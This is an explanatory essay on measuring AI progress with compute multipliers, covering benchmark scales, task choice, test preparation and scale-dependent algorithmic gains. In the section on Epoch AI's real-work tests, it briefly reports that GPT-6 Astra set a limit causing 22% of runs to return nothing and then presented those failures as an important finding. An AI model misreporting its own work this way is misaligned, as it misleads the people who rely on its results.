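Three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. The steps between models are equal on the old scale, but on the new one the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first. Both scales predict the same answers, so no benchmark result can favour one over the other. If the three models came out a year apart, progress would be steady on the old scale and exponential on the new one.

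Supporters of the Rasch model have a partial answer. In that model, a given lead in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question, which gives equal steps a definite meaning. In the two-parameter model, the same lead adds more on some questions than on others. Moses notes that this makes its scales harder to defend as interval scales. Both the Rosetta Stone scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index use two-parameter curves. Even a perfect Rasch scale would only measure the log-odds of answering the chosen questions correctly, so twice the gain in log-odds on mathematics problems need not mean twice the gain in mathematical ability.

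School testing shows that the choice of scale can change conclusions. On several vertical scales from the 1980s, the spread of pupils' scores shrank in later grades, as if weaker pupils were catching up with stronger ones. This shrinkage appeared mostly on scales built with item response theory (IRT), and researchers never established its cause.

Testers often judge a scale by its usefulness, even when theory justifies only ranking the scores, an approach Lord and Novick argued for in 1968. That may be enough for choosing between models, but it doesn't settle whether AI progress is speeding up, because the answer can depend on which scale is used. For general capability, there may be no scale on which equal distances always represent equal improvements.

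### Why compute partly escapes the objection

A compute multiplier doesn't always need equal steps. Suppose an analyst has four reference models, with capabilities on an ordinary scale and on the exponential version of it:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Ordinary scale | Exponential scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 10²³ | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On both scales, model A matches the second reference model and model B matches the fourth, so the effective compute ratio is 10²⁵ / 10²³ = 100.

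The argument works for any rescaling that preserves order. Let f be the reference curve, so that C = f(F), where C is capability and F is training compute. If g is the rescaling, the model's capability becomes g(C) and the curve becomes g(f(F)). Solving g(f(F)) = g(C) gives the same F as before, because g cancels. To calculate the multiplier, we only need to know which reference model each commercial model matches, since the comparison is then made in units of compute.

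Interpolating between reference models makes the result depend slightly on the scale. A model with a capability of 1.6 on the ordinary scale lies halfway between the second and third reference models, so its equivalent compute is 10^23.5. Linear interpolation between the same two models on the exponential scale gives 10^23.45, about 11% less. Whatever the scale, the result lies between 10^23 and 10^24.

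There is no such limit above the largest reference model. Suppose B has a capability of 3.0 instead of 2.2. On the ordinary scale, capability rises by 0.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, so extending the straight line puts B at 10²⁷ FLOP. If we double all distances above 2.2 and leave everything below unchanged, the models stay in the same order and the line fits the four reference models exactly as well as before. But B's capability is now 3.8, which the line puts at 10²⁹ FLOP, so the ratio to A rises from 10,000 to a million.

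Only larger models trained with the same recipe could show which answer is right, because the reference models have identical values on both scales. Until someone trains those larger models, the analyst has to assume that the line stays straight on the chosen scale.

Experiments by Krajewski and colleagues provide some support for short extrapolations, but they covered less than a sevenfold increase in compute. Estimating the ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-5-high requires extending the Llama line by a factor of nearly 300.

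Within the measured range, a multiplier can therefore be valid even if the score scale doesn't have equal steps, but it still depends on the reference family. It also requires that the models can be ranked in a single order of capability. If a model beats a reference model at mathematics but loses to it at reading, its position on the curve differs between the two tests.

### Years of learning

Education researchers have tried a very similar conversion. They usually report a programme's effect in standard deviations of test scores, which few teachers or officials can interpret. To make the result more familiar, some divide the effect by the amount that pupils typically gain in a year:

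years of learning = programme effect ÷ typical yearly gain

Dividing an effect of 0.14 by the grade's typical yearly gain of 0.36 converts it to 0.39 extra years. The yearly gain plays the same role as the compute slope.

RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), a commentary by Matthew Baird and John Pane, calls for an end to expressing effects as years of learning. Their study published the same year had compared this method with three other ways of explaining an effect, and it performed worst.

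Their most extreme example was a personalised-learning programme with an effect of −0.20 on reading in 11th grade, when pupils are about 16 or 17. One method converted the effect into 37 years of learning and another into −276 years. Reading scores barely change at that age, so both methods divided by a number close to zero. The first result was positive because that method's estimate of the yearly gain was also slightly negative.

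Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gain failed in the same two ways, once because the slope was nearly flat and once because it was negative.

Even the most stable estimate in the study, for 6th-grade reading, ranged from 5 to 15 weeks of learning. Compute ratios are more sensitive to the slope because it is in the exponent. Two slope estimates that differ by a factor of three may give ratios of 5 and 125.

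These differences can affect decisions. The NewSchools Venture Fund converted the results of an earlier RAND study into 122 extra days of learning a year, and projected that a $4 billion investment would return $8 billion to $20 billion in benefits. Baird and Pane's preferred method gave 25 days, at which the investment might at best break even, though they said they did not trust that figure either.

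Compute has a clear advantage over school years as a unit because developers have trained the same recipe with different amounts of compute and measured the results, whereas the studies behind the years-of-learning figures did not vary the length of schooling. The training experiments support compute multipliers within the range they tested.

Baird and Pane recommend percentiles instead. In their example, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th to the 56th percentile. This works because pupils form a well-defined population. A percentile among AI models would depend on how many models each company chose to release, and a developer could change every competitor's rank by publishing ten minor variants of one model. Another of their options, reporting how much a programme raises the chance of reaching a fixed standard, suits AI models better. The equivalent is the change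 in the share of a named set of tasks that a model completes to that standard.

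## How the choice of tasks changes the multiplier

If one model is better at programming and another at mathematics, there is no single way to rank their capability, and the effective compute ratio between them depends on which tasks the analyst counts. For example, among the leading models of autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but behind it on software engineering.

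### One pair of models, four ratios

Epoch AI also publishes single-subject versions of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra's scores as 166 on the general index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Fable scores 164 on the general index and 167 on software engineering.

At the average Llama slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 11 index points. If we round this to 10, Astra's two-point lead over Fable on the general index corresponds to a compute ratio of 10^(2/10), or 1.6. On software engineering, Astra is three points behind, so the ratio is 10^(−3/10), or 0.5. The reference recipe would need half as much compute to match Astra's software engineering as to match Fable's.

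Single benchmarks can give more extreme results. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra scored 97.6% and Fable 87.8%, according to OpenAI's launch figures, reprinted by the software vendor Vellum. These percentages fit 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, which give log-odds of 3.69 and 1.97, a gap of 1.71. Dividing this gap by the benchmark's slope converts it to index points. The gap is 8 points if the slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's (0.21) and 21 points if it is as shallow as WeirdML's (0.08).

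| Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Effective compute ratio, Fable to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 97.6% | 7–140 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.2 | 67.0 | 1.0 |
| ECI, software engineering only | 167 | 164 | 0.5 |
| ECI, general | 164 | 166 | 1.6 |

The FrontierMath range is very sensitive to the result on a single problem because Astra's score is nearly perfect. If Astra had missed one more problem, the range would be 3–18 instead of 7–140.

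The general figure is also uncertain. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable at 166, two points higher than Lee had. That revision is as large as the gap between the two models in Lee's comparison.

A newer model from the same company can also be better at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-6 Astra scores four points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the general index, which gives a ratio of 2.5. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.9% and Sol 42.7% on a set of database migration tasks, which gives a ratio between 2.6 and 12 using the same two slopes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra's analysis was better than Sol's on long office tasks but its presentation was worse, so a multiplier for presentation would be below one.

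### What one number leaves out

*a benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to instruments that respond to several things at once. SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming agents, responds strongly to programming ability and more weakly to mathematical ability. If all abilities rose together, this difference wouldn't matter, because every benchmark would rank models in the same order. Researchers have tried to measure how closely abilities rise together.

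The one-number fit by Ho and colleagues explains 71% to 81% of the variation on well-covered benchmarks, and the remaining errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind for tasks that combine text with other media.

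Such an error also converts into compute. If a model's log-odds on a benchmark are r higher than predicted, and the benchmark's slope is α, the model performs as if it were r/α index points more capable. At 10 points per tenfold increase, the factor is

10^(r / (10α))

If the predicted score is 50% and the model scores 62%, r is 0.49. The factor is then 1.7 on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 4.1 on one as shallow as WeirdML.

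In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for a pattern across the whole index by applying principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles a general average. Only one other component was even borderline distinguishable from those found in random data of the same shape.

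This second component gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

The share that one factor explains varies considerably between studies. Ruan and colleagues' first component explained nearly 80%, but their models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and differences in general ability dominate such a sample. Burnham excluded older benchmarks and models with few scores, which probably narrowed the range of ability. The figures from Ho and colleagues are slightly different because they measure how well the fit predicts scores on each benchmark. Treating any of these percentages as a fixed property of AI models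 would be unwise.

Burnham suggests two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a compute multiplier would mean something different in each. In the deep world, it describes progress that would carry over to new tasks. In the contingent world, it is an average over the tasks that developers chose to work on, and a task they ignored could have a multiplier near one. Burnham takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

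Later models show part of the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software engineering persisted across most generations. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

### Four axes or eighteen

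A single difficulty scale is much harder to defend when the comparison includes people. Most people solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easily but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank the two kinds of task correctly for both groups.

A 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI gives each model four abilities instead of one. The model's expected score on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of the four, so strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The fitted axes were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. None of them is a general factor, so there is no single share of variance to quote. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-axis version, though some of that improvement probably comes from the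 human results, which one axis fits badly.

The data can barely support four axes. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before it. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some older and smaller models differently on the agent axis. The second assumption is a drawback when estimating a compute multiplier between successive releases, because it assumes some of the progress that the multiplier is meant to measure.

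ADeLe starts by rating the demands of test questions. A language model rated 16,108 questions on 18 dimensions, most of them taken from research on human cognition. A rating of 0 means that a question does not need the ability, and 5 or more means that it needs a very high level. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the rating at which it answers half of the questions with that rating correctly. Because the ratings describe the questions, adding new models does not change old scores, whereas on the ECI it does.

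ADeLe does not estimate how many separate abilities the models have, so it gives no share of variance. Studies that do estimate this number have disagreed. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors in language models' results, with one by Ilic from the same year, which found one. The number of factors found depends on the range of tests, because factor analysis cannot find an ability that none of the tests measures.

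In the ADeLe results, ability on the knowledge dimensions closely followed model size, while logical reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds improved more in models that write out long chains of reasoning. A technique that teaches a model to reason at length could therefore look like a huge increase in compute on a logic test and almost none on a test of facts. The current version of ADeLe has no questions rated above 5, covers only text, and has results for 21 models, none of them Claude models.

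### How narrow strength becomes a huge number

A training recipe follows a path through these abilities as compute grows. On each ability j,

θ_j = a_j + k_j · log₁₀ C

where C is training compute and k_j is the compute slope for that ability. Matching another model on ability j takes a certain amount of compute. If the other model has the same balance of strengths as the recipe, the amount is the same for every j. Otherwise the recipe never turns into the other model, however far it is scaled.

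If mathematics and software engineering ability both rise with compute at the general rate, no increase in compute would give Fable's recipe Astra's balance of strengths. By the low end of the FrontierMath range, the recipe would need 7 times the compute to match Astra at mathematics. But Fable is already better than Astra at software engineering, and the larger version would be even further ahead.

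Different slopes make things worse. Suppose a developer hires people to demonstrate how to use office software, and trains a model on the recordings. Its score on a test of such work rises from 40% to 55%, a gain of 0.61 in log-odds. How much compute this is worth depends on how quickly the reference family improves at the same test:

| Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute | 40% to 55% expressed as compute |
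|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1,100 times |
| 0.05 | about 10¹² times |

The developer did the same work and got the same gain in all three rows. The slope in the last row is nearly flat, probably because the reference models' training data contain little of the skill. A nearly flat slope also inflated Davidson and colleagues' estimates for Minerva. Distillation can cause the same distortion if it passes on some of the larger model's skills better than others.

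A composite dilutes such a gain. If the composite gap is a weighted average of the gaps in each subject, and every subject uses the same compute slope, then the composite ratio is a weighted geometric mean:

R = R₁^(w₁) × R₂^(w₂) × …

where R₁ is the ratio for the first subject, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to one. A factor of 10 on one of ten equally weighted tests raises the composite ratio by only 10^0.1, or 1.26. If five of the ten tests measure the same skill, the factor is 3.2.

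Changing the weights can change which model is ahead. With ratios of 7 for mathematics and 0.5 for software engineering, equal weights give a combined ratio of 1.9 in Astra's favour. Giving software engineering two thirds of the weight reduces this to 1.2, and Fable is ahead if software engineering gets more than about 74%.

Nobody sets the weights in the ECI by hand, but the fit still has them. A benchmark's influence on a model's score is roughly proportional to

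α² · p(1 − p) / σ²

where α is the benchmark's slope, p is the model's expected score and σ is the noise. This follows from the curve and the noise formula that Epoch AI uses. If the noise is equal, a test as steep as ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as one as shallow as WeirdML. A test on which the model is expected to score 97.6% counts about a tenth as much as an equally steep one on which it is expected to score 50%. This is one reason why a large lead on FrontierMath Tier 4 can have little effect on the general index. It also means that the index may judge two models mainly on different tests, even if both have taken all of them.

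In other composites, somebody chose the weights. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most. The fields include chip design and quantitative trading but not government or real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, even though they describe it as bad at software engineering. A weakness in one of 11 fields may lower the overall score only slightly, so a company that wants a model for programming would need the software engineering result by itself.

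### Preparing for the test

A developer can often raise a benchmark score without seeing the benchmark's questions, by training on similar exercises in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". They distinguish it from training on leaked questions and don't consider it malpractice.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) compares older and newer open models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At equal training compute, the newer models scored higher, which would normally count as a gain in efficiency. After all the models received the same extra training on relevant exercises, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

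In an invented example, two models are trained with the same amount of compute, and the older scores 45% and the newer 55%. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in training compute, the newer model has an efficiency multiplier of 6.3. After both models receive the same preparation, they score 60% and 61%, and the multiplier falls to 1.2 if the slope is unchanged.

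Preparing the models equally also changed the reference curve. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, so the curve is flat for smaller models. With preparation, these abilities appeared in smaller models and improved more gradually. Flat stretches of the curve produce the most absurd multipliers, so equal preparation could make the conversion more stable as well as fairer.

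The ordinary score is better for somebody choosing a model to mark school mathematics, because they benefit from the model's preparation. The adjusted score is better for finding out whether developers now get more general capability from each operation. Outsiders can rarely calculate the adjusted score for the leading commercial models, because it requires training every model in the comparison further.

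Some groups of developers may also prepare for tests more than others. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and proprietary models look smaller than it is. Suppose an open model is 8 index points behind, a compute ratio of 6.3, and 3 points of its score come from extra preparation. Correcting for this widens the gap to 11 points and doubles the ratio to 12.6.

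One way to look for this effect is to test models on work that wasn't designed as a benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compared training for a benchmark to teaching a high school student to the SAT. They tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, which was not good enough to hand over any of the tasks. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

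Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of the ECI, so the index would give a compute ratio near one, but on Epoch AI's tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

In the same month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record ECI score of 174 for Fable 5.2, eight points above the October score for Fable 5.1. That gain converts to about 6 times the compute, and Fable's score on Epoch AI's tasks rose by 17 points. OpenAI's model also gained several points on the index between the two versions, but its average on the tasks stayed at 65%. The tasks may not have been identical in the two rounds.

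Optimisation for benchmarks could explain this, or the tasks could need skills that benchmarks hardly cover, such as judging which findings matter. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a few hard ones can move the average a lot. Epoch AI had also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, so the average leaves out some work that models can already do. The 17-point difference between Fable and Astra cannot be converted into a compute multiplier because there are no results for a reference family on these tasks.

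### In defence of composites

Despite these problems, a composite usually predicts performance on a new task better than any one benchmark does. Ho and colleagues tested this with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Their composite predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

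Some benchmarks did much worse. The predictions from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had a negative R², so guessing the average would have been more accurate. FrontierMath reached an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models. The benchmarks that beat the composite each had at most 13 models to test on.

The choice of tasks matters most when two models are close together. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score is 6 points above its software engineering score, which is equivalent to a factor of 4 in compute. A difference of that size can change whether Astra or Fable ranks higher. GPT-4 and GPT-5-high are 25 to 30 index points apart, so a 6-point change in either direction would still leave GPT-5-high far ahead. For models that are far apart, the compute slope is usually a larger source of error than the choice of tasks.

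### Separate multipliers and honest ranges

If two subjects give different multipliers, an analyst can report both. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates subject scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimating the models' capabilities from the benchmarks in one subject. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks. To get a range for a model's score, Epoch AI repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time with a random selection of that model's results.

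These scores are better for comparing models than for measuring progress. The method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than programming. The ratio of 0.5 between Fable and Astra in software engineering has the same limitation, because it assumes that the general compute slope applies to that subject. A proper multiplier for software engineering needs the reference family's own slope on software engineering tests, but old Llama models probably score too close to zero on the newest tests to provide it.

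Cybersecurity can need a separate multiplier because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI added 34 to build a cybersecurity index, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, with proprietary models.

Another check is to leave out one benchmark at a time. Suppose two models have taken five equally weighted benchmarks, and the gaps between them correspond to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 index points. The average gap is 6, which gives a ratio of 4.0. Without the fifth benchmark the ratio is 2.2, and without the first it is 5.0. Reporting "about 4, or 2.2 to 5.0 depending on the benchmark left out" is much more informative than reporting 4.0 alone, because it shows that a single benchmark accounts for much of the gap.

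Leaving out one test barely changes the multiplier if several others measure the same skill. If a model's developer concentrated on programming, the analyst should remove all the programming benchmarks together. Repeating the calculation without developer-reported scores is also worthwhile. According to Epoch AI, developers may publish their best results selectively, so it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

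Private test sets keep developers from training on the test questions, but a developer who knows that a private test contains competition mathematics can still train the model on thousands of similar problems. Keeping the type of task secret as well would help, but then outsiders could not judge what the score means. The analyst also has to run the reference family on the private test, because they cannot use a slope from a public test to convert the new scores into compute.

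## Why the multiplier depends on training scale

Even when analysts agree on the tasks, a single multiplier holds at every scale only if the two recipes' curves are parallel.

### When the curves are not parallel

Suppose an old and a new recipe each follow a power law with the same floor:

old: L − L∞ = A₁ · C^(−α₁)

new: L − L∞ = A₂ · C^(−α₂)

To find the multiplier, take a model trained with the new recipe on compute C, solve for the compute at which the old recipe reaches the same loss, and divide by C:

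multiplier = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the multiplier is proportional to a power of C. With exponents of 0.050 for the old recipe and 0.060 for the new one, that power is 0.2, so a multiplier of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP becomes 32 at 10²⁴. If the new recipe's exponent is instead 0.048, which is 4% lower than the old one's, a multiplier of 1.4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP falls to 0.8 at 10²⁴, where the new recipe is worse than the old one.

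Capability scales behave the same way, with the slopes k₂ and k₁ in place of the exponents. If the Llama slopes of 0.20 and 0.12 are accurate, Llama 3.1's advantage over Llama 2 would shrink by a factor of 2.5 with each tenfold increase in compute.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible.

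The first experiments were ablations, which replace one modern component with an older one and measure the extra compute needed to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. Most components mattered little. A newer activation function gave a multiplier of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's numbers in a stable range, gave 1.87. Changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05.

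The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicts a combined gain of 3.4x, but when the researchers replaced all four at once, the difference was only 1.3x. They suspect an old component works worse in a modern design than it did in its original one.

The larger gains appeared when they varied the scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older architecture that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The figures changed somewhat between the 2025 version of the study and its 2026 revision:

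| Point of comparison | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, Transformer at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4, Transformer at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 | 29 |
| All changes combined, largest models of 2023 (about 10²² FLOP) | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The first two rows are measurements and the last is an extrapolation. The revision raised the measured multipliers by about a quarter or less, but halved the extrapolated one.

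The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that most extra compute go into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's group derived a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. It gives a multiplier of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 (almost no gain) at 10¹⁹ and about 7 at 10²³.

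The 2025 version extends the calculation to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its estimate of the 2025 compute frontier, and finds a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 91% of the logarithm of the gain.

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400× when compute isn't held fixed. Most of the 155× still comes from replacing the LSTM.

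### Five orders of magnitude

The experiments stop near 10¹⁸ FLOP, or below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Everything the study reports about 10²³ FLOP assumes that the fitted lines stay straight for at least five more orders of magnitude.

In the revised study, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The combined gain for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout this range, which makes that conclusion more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

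Tuning is another source of error. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling up would take 8 times as much compute, which is about as large as the gap between the architectures at a loss of 5.3. A better LSTM setting that nobody has found could therefore shrink the multiplier considerably. It would change the exponent only if it helped large and small models to different degrees.

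The multiplier also depends heavily on which model's training compute is fixed at 10²³ FLOP. With the revised exponents, an LSTM would need about 8,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained at that scale, while a Transformer would need about 1/650 as much to match an LSTM trained at that scale.

Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, finds the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive but warns against relying too much on one paper. The paper reports tests of only a handful of innovations, includes no experiments on training data and leaves out post-training. Ho also points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

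The study may understate scale dependence because of some of its omissions. It assigns a constant gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts designs, in which only some of a model's parameters process each token. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found larger gains, 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### Progress without new algorithms

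If the scaling curves of two training recipes diverge, measured efficiency can rise with scale even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all trained with the same recipe but with increasing amounts of compute. The measured rate of progress depends on the reference recipe. The efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary Transformer because the study treats that gain as constant.

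Building on this, Byrnes (2026) estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. Much of the faster progress that others report would then come from scaling up those two old ideas, along with better data. Byrnes treats software optimisations separately because their gains must stop once 100% of a chip is in use.

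The essay also questions a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is now about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. A company that moves to a larger cluster might at first be able to use only 40% of its peak speed, down from 60% on the smaller one. If engineers restore the share to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outside analyst would already have counted the same improvement as growth in compute.

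As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs about $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but many other combinations would too, so the example shows only that the argument is consistent with the total.

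One person replying to Byrnes objected that Gundlach's group tested about six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. They also pointed to three model families, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, take roughly ten times as much compute as DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. None of the three used distillation, and Gopher even followed the older Kaplan rule.

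Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data could explain the gap, since it contained about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison shows that training recipes can differ tenfold in efficiency for reasons that a short list of algorithms leaves out, but it is poor evidence about progress over time because the most efficient of the three families is the oldest.

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments to separate the two explanations. They chose a representative open model recipe and a representative public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, newer data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and newer model recipes gave 3.7, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

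Multiplying these gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the directly measured gain from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, multiplying separate gains greatly overstates their combined effect.

The relative contributions of data and algorithms may also change with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little spare capacity for bad text. Forethought cites a study that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The factor of 12 for data could then be much smaller for the largest models, while the factor of 3.7 for model recipes could be larger.

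### Optimizers and the shrinking gain

The best-studied gain that may shrink comes from changing the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW, long the standard, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon treat each layer's parameters as a matrix, and their developers have often claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each separately. Tuning the learning rate alone made a widely used AdamW setup up to twice as fast, enough to cancel many of the speedups claimed for the alternatives. The matrix-based optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

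These figures are in training tokens. A matrix-based optimizer also needs extra computation at each step, which good engineering can keep below 10%, so a multiplier of 1.1 in tokens may save almost no FLOP. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lower loss no longer led to better benchmark scores. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

A small difference between the curves is enough to produce the decline. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the largest model in the study uses about 85 times as much compute as the smallest. If the multiplier falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range, it scales as compute to the power of about −0.05, so the two exponents would differ by about 5%.

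Total compute doesn't fully determine the multiplier, however. The advantage of the matrix-based optimizers grew as the researchers added training data to a model of fixed size, but shrank as they added parameters. Two developers who use the same compute could therefore see different gains if one trains a small model for a long time and the other trains a larger model.

Later experiments make it less clear that the gain has to shrink. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and other settings by rules that depend on the model's size. Muon and two similar optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings were scaled incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

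Small differences in loss could explain why the two groups disagree. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can move a measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, which at the upper end is as large as the whole decline from 1.4 to 1.1.

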